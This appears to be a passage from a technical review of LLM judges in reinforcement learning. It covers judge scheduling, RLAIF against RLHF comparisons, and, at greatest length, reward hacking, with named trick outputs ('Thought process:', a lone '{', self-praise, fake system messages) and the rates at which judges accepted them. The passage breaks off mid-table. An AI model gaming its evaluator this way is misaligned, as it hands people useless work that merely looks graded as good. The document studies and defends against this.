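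An equal split between policy and judge isn't unusual, as Liu and colleagues also gave half of their servers to the judge. The sixfold slowdown from their pairwise comparisons would turn a two-day run into a twelve-day one. The judge's speed, rather than the policy's, would then limit how many experiments a group can run.

### Judging while the policy is still writing

Some rollouts finish long before others, so a judge can start scoring them while the policy is still generating the rest. Engineers call this asynchronous judging. The update still happens only after every rollout has a score, so the policy learns from the same rollouts and rewards as it would if judging started after all the rollouts were finished. In asynchronous training, by contrast, the policy also learns from rollouts generated by an older version of itself, which may reduce accuracy.

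Zhou and colleagues estimate the benefit with a simple formula:

step time = max(writing time, judging time) + update time.

For their original judge this gives max(40, 60) + 15 = 75 seconds instead of 115. For the faster judge it gives 55 seconds, the same as for an instant one. These figures are calculated, not measured, and assume perfect overlap. In practice the judge can't start until the first rollout is complete, or finish until some time after the last one.

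Measurements by Weng and colleagues show the size of this error in one case. For their slower judge, the formula gives a step time of 247 + 160 = 407 seconds, but the actual step took 449 seconds. Overlapping made training about 1.25 times as fast, compared with the almost 1.4 times predicted by the formula.

*RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of scheduling rewards on policies of three sizes. Overlapping scoring with writing made training 1.48 times as fast for a policy with 7 billion parameters, 1.35 times for 14 billion and 1.18 times for 32 billion. The larger policies could also write longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens for the largest, so writing took up more of each step and overlapping saved a smaller share of the time.

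These speedups are for training on a mix of tasks, only some of which used an LLM judge. A rule checked the maths problems, the programming tasks required running the policy's code, and a judge with 7 billion parameters assessed the other questions. Running code can be slow because a faulty program may run until it hits a time limit.

In a separate test on judged tasks only, Gao and colleagues found that judging took 7% of each step, while writing the rollouts took 71%. If judging had added no time, that run would have been at most 1.08 times as fast. Judging took 52% of the step for Zhou and colleagues, whose judge was several times larger than the policy and checked each rollout against about a dozen criteria. Their rollouts were also shorter, with a limit of 4,096 tokens compared with 16,000 in Gao and colleagues' test. So a developer needs to know how long each part of a step takes before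 deciding whether a faster judge is worthwhile.

When judging overlaps with generation, a common arrangement is to reserve a fixed share of the GPUs, such as a quarter, for the judge. Gao and colleagues found that a GPU reserved for their judge used only about 23% of its computing capacity on average, because finished rollouts arrived a few at a time. They therefore ran the judge and the policy on the same GPUs. The two models together may not fit in a GPU's memory, so the researchers kept most of the judge in the server's main memory and loaded it one layer at a time.

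Reserving GPUs for the judge can even make training slower than using all the GPUs for each stage in turn. In *StageBreaker*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained video-generation models using judges that examined many frames of each video and reasoned at length before scoring it. In the original arrangement, all the GPUs generated the videos, then judged them, then updated the policy. Moving the judge to its own GPUs and having it score each video as soon as it was ready slowed training by 20–29%.

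A simplified example shows why. Suppose 16 GPUs take 40 seconds to generate the videos, 30 to judge them and 50 to update the policy, or 120 seconds in total. If seven of the GPUs are reserved for the judge and nine for the policy, generating takes 71 seconds and judging 69. Even if the two overlap perfectly, they take 71 seconds, about the same as the 70 seconds they took in turn, because the amount of work and the number of GPUs haven't changed. But the update now has only nine GPUs, so it takes 89 seconds instead of 50. The whole step takes 160 seconds, a third longer than before.

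The judge's GPUs were idle for 64% of each step, while the policy's GPUs did all the generating and updating. Only about two-thirds of the judging time overlapped with that work, so the policy's GPUs were also idle for 13% of each step as they waited for the last scores.

Overlapping the judge's work with the policy's saves time when it uses GPUs that would otherwise be idle. With text, GPUs are often idle for long periods. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the longest rollouts were 25 to 32 times as long as a typical one, and GPUs with shorter rollouts had to wait for them. The video models took nearly the same time for every video, so their GPUs had little idle time. Weng and colleagues gained from overlapping for a different reason. Their judge had its own GPUs with or without overlapping, so overlapping took none from the policy.

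Peng and colleagues found a way to use the idle time in the video case as well. To update the policy, the training software calculates how to change the weights to make each output more likely. The reward determines only how far to move the weights and in which direction. The policy's GPUs can therefore do most of this calculation before the reward arrives, then multiply the result by the advantage.

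The algorithm limits each update differently for positive and negative advantages, so the system calculates both versions and keeps the right one when the score arrives. This needs little memory because the method trains only a small set of weights added to the model.

The new system also moves some of the policy's work to the judge's GPUs. It ran up to 1.41 times as fast as taking turns and up to 1.81 times as fast as simple overlapping. It produces the same update as before, so the speedup doesn't require a smaller or less thorough judge.

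## Do models trained on AI feedback match those trained on human feedback?

Lee and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2023 and published it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2024. For each of three tasks, they trained one policy with a reward model trained on human labels and another with a reward model trained on a language model's labels, keeping everything else the same. Human raters showed no clear preference between the two on summaries or helpful conversation, but they rated the policy trained on AI labels higher on avoiding harm. There seem to be few later experiments of this kind, and at least one gave a worse result for AI labels.

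### The same pairs with human and AI labels

The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation and replying harmlessly. Public datasets already contained pairs of outputs with a person's choice for each pair, including 92,000 pairs of summaries and more than 40,000 pairs of replies for each dialogue task. Lee and colleagues kept the pairs and had PaLM 2 L, the largest version of the model, make its own choices. It wrote an explanation before choosing between summaries or helpful replies, and for harmlessness it saw two worked examples instead. Each label was a probability averaged over both orders of the candidates.

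The policies and reward models all started from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest version. The baseline was the policy before reinforcement learning, trained only to imitate example answers. Raters ranked the policies' outputs without ties. For harmlessness, they instead marked each reply separately as harmful or harmless, because many replies were equally safe.

| Human raters' verdicts | As rated | Corrected for length |
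|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful replies: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful replies: RLHF preferred to baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful replies: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless replies: baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless replies: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
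| Harmless replies: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

The second column corrects for length because people often prefer longer answers. Summaries from the RLAIF and RLHF policies averaged 164 and 161 characters, against 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated how the chance of winning depends on relative length, then calculated the win rate for outputs of equal length. This removed more than half of the policies' advantage over the baseline on summaries, but RLAIF and RLHF stayed close to each other. The correction is rough, and in a second evaluation RLHF's corrected win rate over the baseline was 67% instead of 61%.

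Finding no significant difference also does not show that two policies are equally good. If one comparison used 500 of the roughly 2,000 sets of outputs that people rated, its margin of error would be about 4.4 percentage points, and a true preference of 53% to 47% could go undetected.

The 12-point gap in harmlessness was statistically significant, but the raters judged only harm, so a policy that refused every request would have scored 100%.

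The policies matched even though the AI labels often differed from the human ones. On new pairs of summaries, the reward model trained on human labels predicted people's choices 79.3% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels did so 74.2% of the time. For helpful replies, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. Part of the gap probably exists because the test labels came from the same pool of annotators as the human training labels, so the reward model trained on human labels could pick up habits of theirs that other readers don't share.

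Lee and colleagues note that the AI labeller's 78% agreement with human choices on summaries is slightly above the 73–77% agreement among human annotators. This comparison is biased in the labeller's favour, because they tested it only on pairs where the annotator was confident.

The experiment's date and scale limit how far the result applies. The policy was the smallest model in a 2023 family, and its summaries could be at most 128 tokens long. The experiment did not test whether AI labels would match human ones for a long medical report or a large programming task. Lee and colleagues wrote that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law. They also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but neither human nor AI feedback gave a meaningful improvement on it after they corrected for length.

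Later papers still rely on this experiment but do not always describe it accurately. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) says it found that people preferred the models trained with RLAIF, which is true only of the harmlessness task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field's statistics, is more careful, stating that RLAIF can match RLHF on tasks such as summarization and dialogue.

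### A judge no stronger than the policy

In the main experiment, the labeller was much larger than the policy. Lee and colleagues repeated the summarization run with a labeller the same size as the policy, PaLM 2 XS, which was a far worse judge. It agreed with human choices on 62.7% of pairs. In 56% of pairs, it picked the same position, usually the second, even after the candidates swapped places. The larger labeller, PaLM 2 L, did this in 18% of pairs and usually picked the first.

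Raters still preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the larger labeller. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07), and after the length correction both figures were 59%. The weaker labeller may have done so little damage because a reward model that learns from tens of thousands of labels can average out many random errors, though not errors that the labeller makes consistently.

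The researchers then switched to direct-RLAIF, in which PaLM 2 XS scored the rollouts directly, without a separate reward model. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's in 74% of comparisons. They also preferred them to summaries from the same-size run 60% of the time, or 56% after the length correction. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring did better because it avoids the reward model's copying errors and staleness. The experiment can't show how much each problem mattered, since removing the reward model removes both.

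A third possibility is that judges are better at scoring outputs one at a time than at comparing them. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) tested several judges on 1,000 examples from the same three tasks. The judges agreed with human choices more often when they scored the two outputs separately and the higher score won than when they compared the pair. However, position bias may have lowered the pairwise figure, because it is the average agreement over the two orders, not the agreement of one combined verdict.

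For helpful replies, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model. Raters preferred the trained policy to that starting model 66% of the time, so a model can improve using its own scores, at least on this task and for this length of training. Lee and colleagues did not directly compare this policy with the RLHF policy, which had beaten the same starting model 64% of the time.

### Is the judge only a stronger teacher?

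The main objection to RLAIF is that its gains may come from using a stronger model, and that a developer could get them more simply by training on that model's answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this on several open-weight models in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. At the time, developers often trained such models to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then used preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second step could therefore be making up for GPT-3.5's weaker answers in the first.

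Their RLAIF runs used 10% of the prompts for imitation and the rest for AI feedback. Instead of a reward model, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the labelled pairs themselves. For a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l, it minimises

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π₀(y_l))]),

where π is the policy's probability of writing an output, π₀ is the starting model's, and β controls how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred output becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

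Among models first trained to imitate GPT-3.5, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude typically raised win rates by more than 10 points, but Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. Imitating the stronger model's answers without any feedback worked as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the initial answers and gave the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing.

The evaluation should have favoured RLAIF, because the model that gave the feedback also judged the final answers, using the same prompt. But an evaluator may score answers in its own style higher, and imitation teaches that style most directly. Human raters could have settled this, but the evaluation used only models as judges.

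Sharma and colleagues explain the result partly by what the policy is able to write. In a simplified problem with 100 possible outputs, the teacher's typical output was better than about 80% of them and the student's better than about 40%. They calculated the policy that preference training would reach as

π(a) ∝ π_s(a) exp(r(a)/β),

where π_s(a) is the student's starting probability of output a, r(a) is its learned reward and β is 0.1. If one output's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, training multiplies its relative probability by e⁵, or about 148. An output that started out 100,000 times rarer than the other would still be nearly 700 times rarer. Imitation has no such difficulty, since it shows the student good outputs directly.

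Another of their experiments fits this explanation less well, because the base model affected the score more than which model's answers it was trained on. Mistral 7B scored 68.5% when trained on preference pairs built from the answers of the weaker Llama 7B, almost as high as the 71.1% it reached with pairs built from its own answers. Llama, trained on Mistral's pairs, rose only from 45.0% to 47.6%.

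The objection concerns whether AI feedback is better than imitation, not whether AI labels are as good as human ones, so it doesn't contradict the match that Lee and colleagues found. Their helpful-dialogue run also partly answers the objection, because it used a single model and so had no stronger model to imitate. A developer training its most capable model is in the same position. Sharma and colleagues limit their own claim, and expect AI feedback to work well if the judge is accurate and the policy sometimes writes very good answers. Reinforcement learning gives the policy more chances to write such answers than their DPO runs did, because the policy keeps writing new rollouts as it improves.

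### Newer comparisons

The closest recent equivalent is an experiment in *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), which used DPO to train policies on the same pairs with either the original human labels or labels from GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each policy's outputs with those of a supervised baseline. On Reddit summaries, the policy trained on human labels won 60.2% of these comparisons and the one trained on AI labels won 59.2%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the figures were 55.7% and 49.2%, so training on AI labels brought no improvement over the baseline.

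The summary result agrees with the earlier one, but the dialogue result does not, even though GPT-4o is a much newer labeller than PaLM 2. The training method may partly explain this. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found DPO to be the method most sensitive to wrong labels. Its labels came from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, rather than an LLM judge. In one DPO test, human raters preferred the policy trained on probe labels in 21.7% of comparisons and the policy trained on 50,000 original labels in 60.9%. With IPO, a related method, the policy trained on probe labels did better. Four people recruited on campus judged 250 pairs of responses, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight.

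Other recent work tests LLM judges without training a policy on their labels, and suggests that they do worse where people's preferences are unusual or require expertise. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human comparisons of where advertisements appear in chatbot answers. Before fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter model was the worst judge tested, but after DPO on these comparisons it agreed with people significantly better than leading models that were only prompted. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), three LLM judges tried to predict which of two AI-generated hypotheses a scientist had rated higher, but their accuracy was around chance and sometimes below it. The judges included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, which newer models have since overtaken, but a policy trained on their labels would have learned almost nothing about what scientists value.

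Weng and colleagues had non-expert annotators compare one of their judge-trained policies with its starting model, without knowing which was which. There was no policy trained on human labels for comparison. By majority vote, the annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of cases and the starting model in 8.7%. For a panel of four LLM judges, the figures were 63.3% and 13.3%. The main difference was that people declared more ties. Excluding ties, the trained policy won about 85% of the time with people and 83% with the LLM judges. This small check supports the claim that people can also prefer a policy trained on a judge's scores, but they might have liked one trained on human labels more.

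### Letting people label only some of the examples

If AI labels are wrong for only some pairs, people could label just those pairs. Adding AI labels to human ones may not help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, and the resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time. The policy trained with human labels alone beat it 74% of the time, but the difference was not significant.

More AI labels wouldn't necessarily correct the labeller's bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines this bias as the difference between the probability that a person prefers an output and the probability that the AI labeller does. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, but the labeller chooses A 80% of the time. An estimate from a million AI labels would be very close to 80%, which is still 20 percentage points too high. Measuring that gap requires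 some human labels.

Xu and colleagues tried to find the pairs where the human labels would be most useful. Their method works in rounds.

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model learns from the labels.
2. For each pair, the software subtracts the reward of the rejected output from that of the chosen one. A large positive difference means that the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o's label. A small or negative one means that the label fits poorly with the others.
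3. The software reverses the labels with the most negative differences, which are probably wrong. People label pairs from the next, less certain group.
4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and from the AI labels that look reliable. Many of the doubtful pairs are left out.

The researchers ran this on a quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label everything. People supplied labels for 6% of the full dialogue dataset and 7% of the summary dataset. Agreement with human choices on new pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% for dialogue and from 78.8% to 88.0% for summaries. At one minute per comparison, labeling 7% of a 92,000-pair dataset, or about 6,400 pairs, would take people about 107 hours, compared with more than 1,500 hours for the whole dataset.

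Policies trained on the new labels beat the supervised baseline 58.1% of the time on dialogue and 62.3% on summaries, slightly more often than those trained entirely on human labels. With the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs, the figures were only 52.5% and 59.8%. In a test on the dialogue data, the full method raised agreement from 75.0% to 87.7%, while five rounds without human labels raised it only to 75.7%. Using human labels without either the extra weight or the removal of doubtful pairs raised it only to 75.8%.

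Xu and colleagues think their method beat full human labelling because it removed inconsistent labels. If so, the same cleaning might have improved the fully human dataset, and a fair comparison would use the cleaned version. It's also possible that training on labels that began with GPT-4o produces answers that another language model, Claude, happens to rate highly. The experiment shows that a small number of human labels can be effective when carefully selected, but not that 6% is generally enough.

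Other developers mix the two sources differently. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an open reward model project, uses human-verified labels to guide a language model as it labels more pairs. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains assistants to handle private information, people annotate two example responses for each training prompt. An LLM judge reads those annotations whenever it scores a new response to the same prompt. Each training prompt had 2.47 annotators on average, and their annotations can guide the scoring of any number of rollouts. A second version trains a reward model on the annotations, which can score responses to prompts that no one has annotated.

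### Use in a released model

xAI has described using model-written grades in a commercial system. In its announcement of Grok 4.1 in November 2025, the company wrote that it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, and that reasoning models had served as the reward models. These models could evaluate responses "autonomously" and at scale. None of those four qualities has an answer key.

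Before the announcement, xAI gave preliminary versions of Grok to a growing share of its users over two weeks. A gradual release can show how people who had no part in a model's reward react to it. It can't show whether human labels would have produced a better model, because that would require training a second version of Grok on them.

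## Which judge errors does training find, and why?

Whether a policy learns to exploit a flaw in its judge depends on how consistently the judge rewards the flawed outputs and how often the policy writes them. In small experiments, researchers have used these two quantities to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first.

### Errors that show up before training

Researchers can find many of a judge's errors without training a policy, by giving the judge chosen outputs and recording its verdicts. Some judges prefer whichever output comes first or last in the prompt, as PaLM 2 did in the comparisons described earlier. Others prefer the longer of two equally good answers, or give extra credit for self-praise, such as a closing claim that the answer meets all the user's requirements. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based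 Reinforcement Learning*, cite reports of length bias and self-praise from real training runs with rubrics.

A policy can't exploit a judge's preference for one position, because the training software decides the order of the outputs. That preference only makes the judge's choices less accurate. But a policy can learn to write longer answers or to praise its own answers if the judge favors either.

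The most extreme of these errors is accepting a nearly empty answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this error when a training run failed, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked these responses as correct even though it had the correct answer in its prompt.

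They then tested ten near-empty responses on questions from five datasets. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. The table compares how often five judges accepted these responses with the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a test set of ordinary answers with human labels.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Near-empty answers accepted (average) | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
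|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

All five judges were at least 92% accurate, but their average rates of accepting near-empty answers ranged from 6% to 81%. An accuracy test can't reveal this error unless its test answers include near-empty ones, such as a single colon.

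The question in the judge's prompt seems to be part of the cause. When Zhao and colleagues removed it and left only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate on school maths problems fell from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Newer judges can still make errors of this kind, even when the prompt leaves out the question. Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, with such a prompt. It accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of 471 maths problems, but almost none of the other trick answers. Another 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted each trick answer on at most 1.5% of problems.

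### Random and systematic errors

Wang and colleagues write a judge's score as a sum of three terms:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise in the judge's scores varies at random from one output to the next, while bias depends on features of the output. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge adds 0.1 to any answer that ends with self-praise. The noise usually hides this bonus in a single answer, but averaging over 10,000 such answers shrinks the noise to about 0.01 and leaves the bonus at 0.1. Training averages over many rollouts in the same way, so even a small bias can affect what the policy learns.

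Asking the judge several times also reduces only the noise. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B reason before its verdict and took the majority of five verdicts. It then accepted near-empty answers to school maths problems 95.5% of the time, up from 87.6%. Its average acceptance rate across all five datasets fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. They changed the reasoning and the voting together, so the effect of each is unclear.

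For a judge that only accepts or rejects, a short calculation shows why random errors slow learning. Let f be the share of bad outputs that the judge accepts and m the share of good outputs that it rejects. A good output earns 1 − m on average and a bad one earns f, so the difference is

J = 1 − f − m.

J is 1 when the judge makes no errors. If the judge accepts 20% of bad outputs and rejects 20% of good ones, good outputs get an average reward of 0.8 and bad ones 0.2, so J, the difference, is 0.6. The updates still favour good outputs, but less strongly. At J = 0 the rewards carry no information about quality, and below zero they favour bad outputs.

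*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and finds that random errors mostly slow learning down. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2. Its score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

But random errors can also do harm. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. In another, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual outputs lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In training with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, scores fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, although an unusual training setup may explain part of that. The kind of error matters too. In a programming experiment with J fixed at 0.3, the policy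 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. With no errors, it scored 20.8.

### How a systematic error changes what the policy learns

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if, among outputs of equal correctness, it doesn't depend on the question or the output's content. The rate of random errors therefore stays the same throughout training. A systematic error depends on the question and the output, so its rate can rise or fall as the policy changes.

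To compare the two, researchers planted errors in a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The checker was a program instead of an LLM judge, so they always knew whether an answer was correct. They trained two policies, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 256 rollouts per step.

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did a systematic error in which the checker rejected correct answers containing a common marker for mathematical formulas. The policy first stopped using the marker and then learned the arithmetic as usual. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker rejected correct answers written in English, the policy switched to Chinese.

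Systematic false positives did more damage. When the checker accepted answers close to the correct one, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned a reward, so the policy had little left to learn from and stopped improving. Its accuracy didn't fall, because getting close to the right answer doesn't conflict with getting it exactly right.

Two other checkers accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and collapsed to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for a policy trained with a correct checker. The first policy opened with "Certainly!" and mostly still worked through the sum. Including "python" led the second to write something like a computer program and invent its output, which was useless for the task. For the sum above, it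 gave −33.054, when the correct answer is 79.637.

The false-positive rate before training didn't predict these outcomes. Some policies collapsed even though the initial rate was very low. In one comparison, accepting near misses on only one side of the correct value led to collapse. Accepting them on both sides is a larger error, but it led only to a plateau.

Gupta and Joshi report that a better predictor was how often the policy initially used the trigger, multiplied by how far outputs with the trigger scored above their group's average. The policy never exploited a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

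### Predicting which flaw comes first

Lyu and colleagues tested a similar idea with real LLM judges. They define the *exposure* of a trick answer as the number of rewards it can be expected to earn per training step:

exposure = N × p × f,

where N is the number of rollouts per step, p is the share of the starting policy's outputs that use the trick, and f is the judge's false-positive rate for it.

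Suppose a step has 256 rollouts. If the policy produces a trick 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the trick is rewarded 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3.1 times per step on average. A trick that the policy produces 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times. The policy should exploit the first trick sooner because it is rewarded more often, even though a test of the judge alone would rank the second as more dangerous.

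The researchers had to plant the tricks in their policy by fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples. Most were the policy's own correct answers to maths problems, but the researchers replaced some of the answers with tricks from the 14 families. These tricks included the bracket, the opener, claims that the answer is correct, fake system messages and strings of random characters.

Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers made three starting policies and rotated the shares so that every family appeared once at each level. The judge's false-positive rates were the same for all three, so if the policies exploited different tricks, the cause had to be how often they produced them.

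Before each run, they measured how often the starting policy used each trick and recorded a prediction. They counted a trick as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted test outputs had risen by at least five percentage points at two tests in a row.

The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four judges each trained all three starting policies, once on hard problems and once on easy ones, for 24 runs. The other three judges, used to check whether the method carried over to new judges, trained the same policies on hard problems only, for another nine runs. The last three runs were controls with no planted tricks.

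The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the trick with the highest exposure, which is the trick's false-positive rate multiplied by how often the policy produced it. That trick had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and was the one the policy produced most often in only two. In five runs, it led on neither measure.

Whether training finds a judge's error depends partly on how often the starting policy produces the output that triggers it. The judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted the lone bracket on 84.7% of problems, but the researchers correctly predicted that the starting policy with the lowest share of brackets would not learn to exploit this.

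False-positive rates alone were much better at predicting whether a policy would exploit a trick at all. Lyu and colleagues measured this with a statistic that is 1 if every exploited trick ranks above every unexploited one, and 0.5 for random guesses. Over the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure scored 0.974, the false-positive rate 0.937, and the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers 0.379, which is worse than guessing. The 97.9%-accurate verifier described earlier led to exploitation in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the 93.3%-accurate model its developers had made it from did so in only one.

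In the main runs, planted tricks replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect to find by accident. The researchers therefore ran six more tests with only two tricks each, making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure would predict a different winner from one of its two factors, how often the policy produces a trick and how often the judge accepts it. In two runs with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the policy produced "{" about 2.5% of the time and the judge accepted it on 69% of problems. The policy produced "Thought process:" only about 0.6% of the time, but the judge accepted it on 86%. "{" had about three times the exposure and came first in both runs. Exposure correctly predicted which trick came first in all six tests.

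### How soon exploitation starts and what follows it

Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would start. For the 12 main runs, Lyu and colleagues fitted

t ≈ 281 × x^(−1.03),

where t is the training step and x the exposure. This is close to 281 divided by the exposure, so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. For the 3.1-reward trick in the example above, the formula gives about step 89.

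One explanation is that a trick needs to earn a certain number of rewards before it spreads. In the main runs, the first tricks had earned between 234 and 804 rewards when the researchers detected exploitation. No trick with a starting exposure below 1.92 reached that point within the 300 steps of a main run. The 1.2-reward trick would therefore probably have stayed rare if the policy had exploited nothing else.

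But exposure predicts only which exploit the policy finds first. In the two Qwen2.5-7B runs, the policy began to exploit the bracket by step 40, but by step 300 "Thought process:" had replaced it. Once brackets fill most of each group, the average reward is close to 0.69, the rate at which the judge accepts brackets. Under the advantage formula given earlier, an opener that earns 0.86 on average then has a positive average advantage, while a bracket's is close to zero, so training favors the opener.

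A trick can take over this way only if the policy still produces it. In one run with another pair, the trick with the higher false-positive rate had already disappeared from the outputs, and the first trick remained.

Blocking one trick did little to stop exploitation. In four more runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one trick. In two of them, they blocked the trick with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy still exploited the trick it had exploited before. In the other two, they blocked the trick the policy had exploited first, and it began exploiting a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than exploitation had begun in the original run.

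Exposure predicted the right trick in three of these four runs. In the fourth, it predicted a fake system message that the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge accepted 26% of all the starting policy's outputs, so the message was hardly better than an ordinary answer, and the policy never learned to rely on it.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

All 12 cases of exploitation were on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, compared with five to seven times for easy problems. Among the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, exploitation occurred only on the hard problems in seven.

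The judges accepted 14.7% of trick answers on both hard and easy problems, but they accepted a smaller share of ordinary answers on hard ones. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of rollouts on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones. An accepted trick on a hard problem therefore scored further above its group's average and got about 2.6 times as large an advantage.

On easy problems, a trick can lower the policy's expected reward. If a judge accepts a trick 60% of the time and ordinary answers 64% of the time, the policy earns slightly more by attempting the problem. On a hard problem where ordinary answers earn a reward only 21% of the time, the same trick nearly triples the expected reward. When Lyu and colleagues added this comparison between tricks and ordinary answers to their formula, its score for predicting exploited tricks rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

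Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because the hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources.

### What happens without planted tricks

None of the three control runs showed exploitation within 300 steps, whereas all three matching runs with planted tricks showed it. The control runs used the judge that was easiest to fool, and their policy had the same fine-tuning as the policies in the other runs, but without the tricks.

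This is because the original policy very rarely gave trick answers (the rate is given earlier). Even if a judge accepted every such answer, the policy would earn only 0.028 rewards per step from them, or about eight in a whole run, compared with the 234 or more earned from the exploited tricks. The experiment shows which planted trick a policy will exploit first, but not how often policies discover such tricks by themselves or whether the same predictions would work for tricks outside the 14 families. The policy was also small, and all the problems had whole-number answers.

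Other policies have found similar tricks that no one had planted. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the outputs were "Thought Process:" by the end of the failed run that Zhao and colleagues describe. They also report that when a policy trained on maths problems with a yes-or-no judge, five of ten runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty outputs. In a third case, the reward diverged from the true score only near step 450, so a 300-step run would not have shown this.

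A policy that stops writing too early leaves an empty answer or only an opening phrase, so some policies may produce these by accident often enough for training to find them. That could also explain why only half of the ten runs collapsed, since the repeated runs differed only in their random choices.

### Biases planted in the judge

Wang and colleagues planted the flaw in the judge instead of the policy, so the policy had to discover it during training. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two LLM judges. One grades the output against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. The other only checks whether the output has a particular feature, and if so, adds a bonus:

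reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Because the researchers keep the two parts separate, they can see whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the bonus. The rubric score is also an LLM judgment, but when two of the researchers graded a sample of outputs by hand, their scores differed from it by only 0.095 on average.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained either on following instructions or on answering health questions, with one of four biases:

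- **Wording:** a bonus for certain words or phrases, such as "empower" in the instruction task and "feel free" at the end of a health answer.
- **Tone:** a bonus for blessings and friendly closing remarks.
- **Self-praise:** a bonus for statements that the answer is good or meets the user's needs.
- **Format:** a bonus for a fixed structure, such as exactly three sections.

This gave eight settings, with one run each. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the reward was clearly above the rubric score and the feature was common among the highest-scoring outputs. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The 12 results were close together for most runs, but for the format bias they ranged from step 301 to step 443.

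| Task | Bias | Start of exploitation (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
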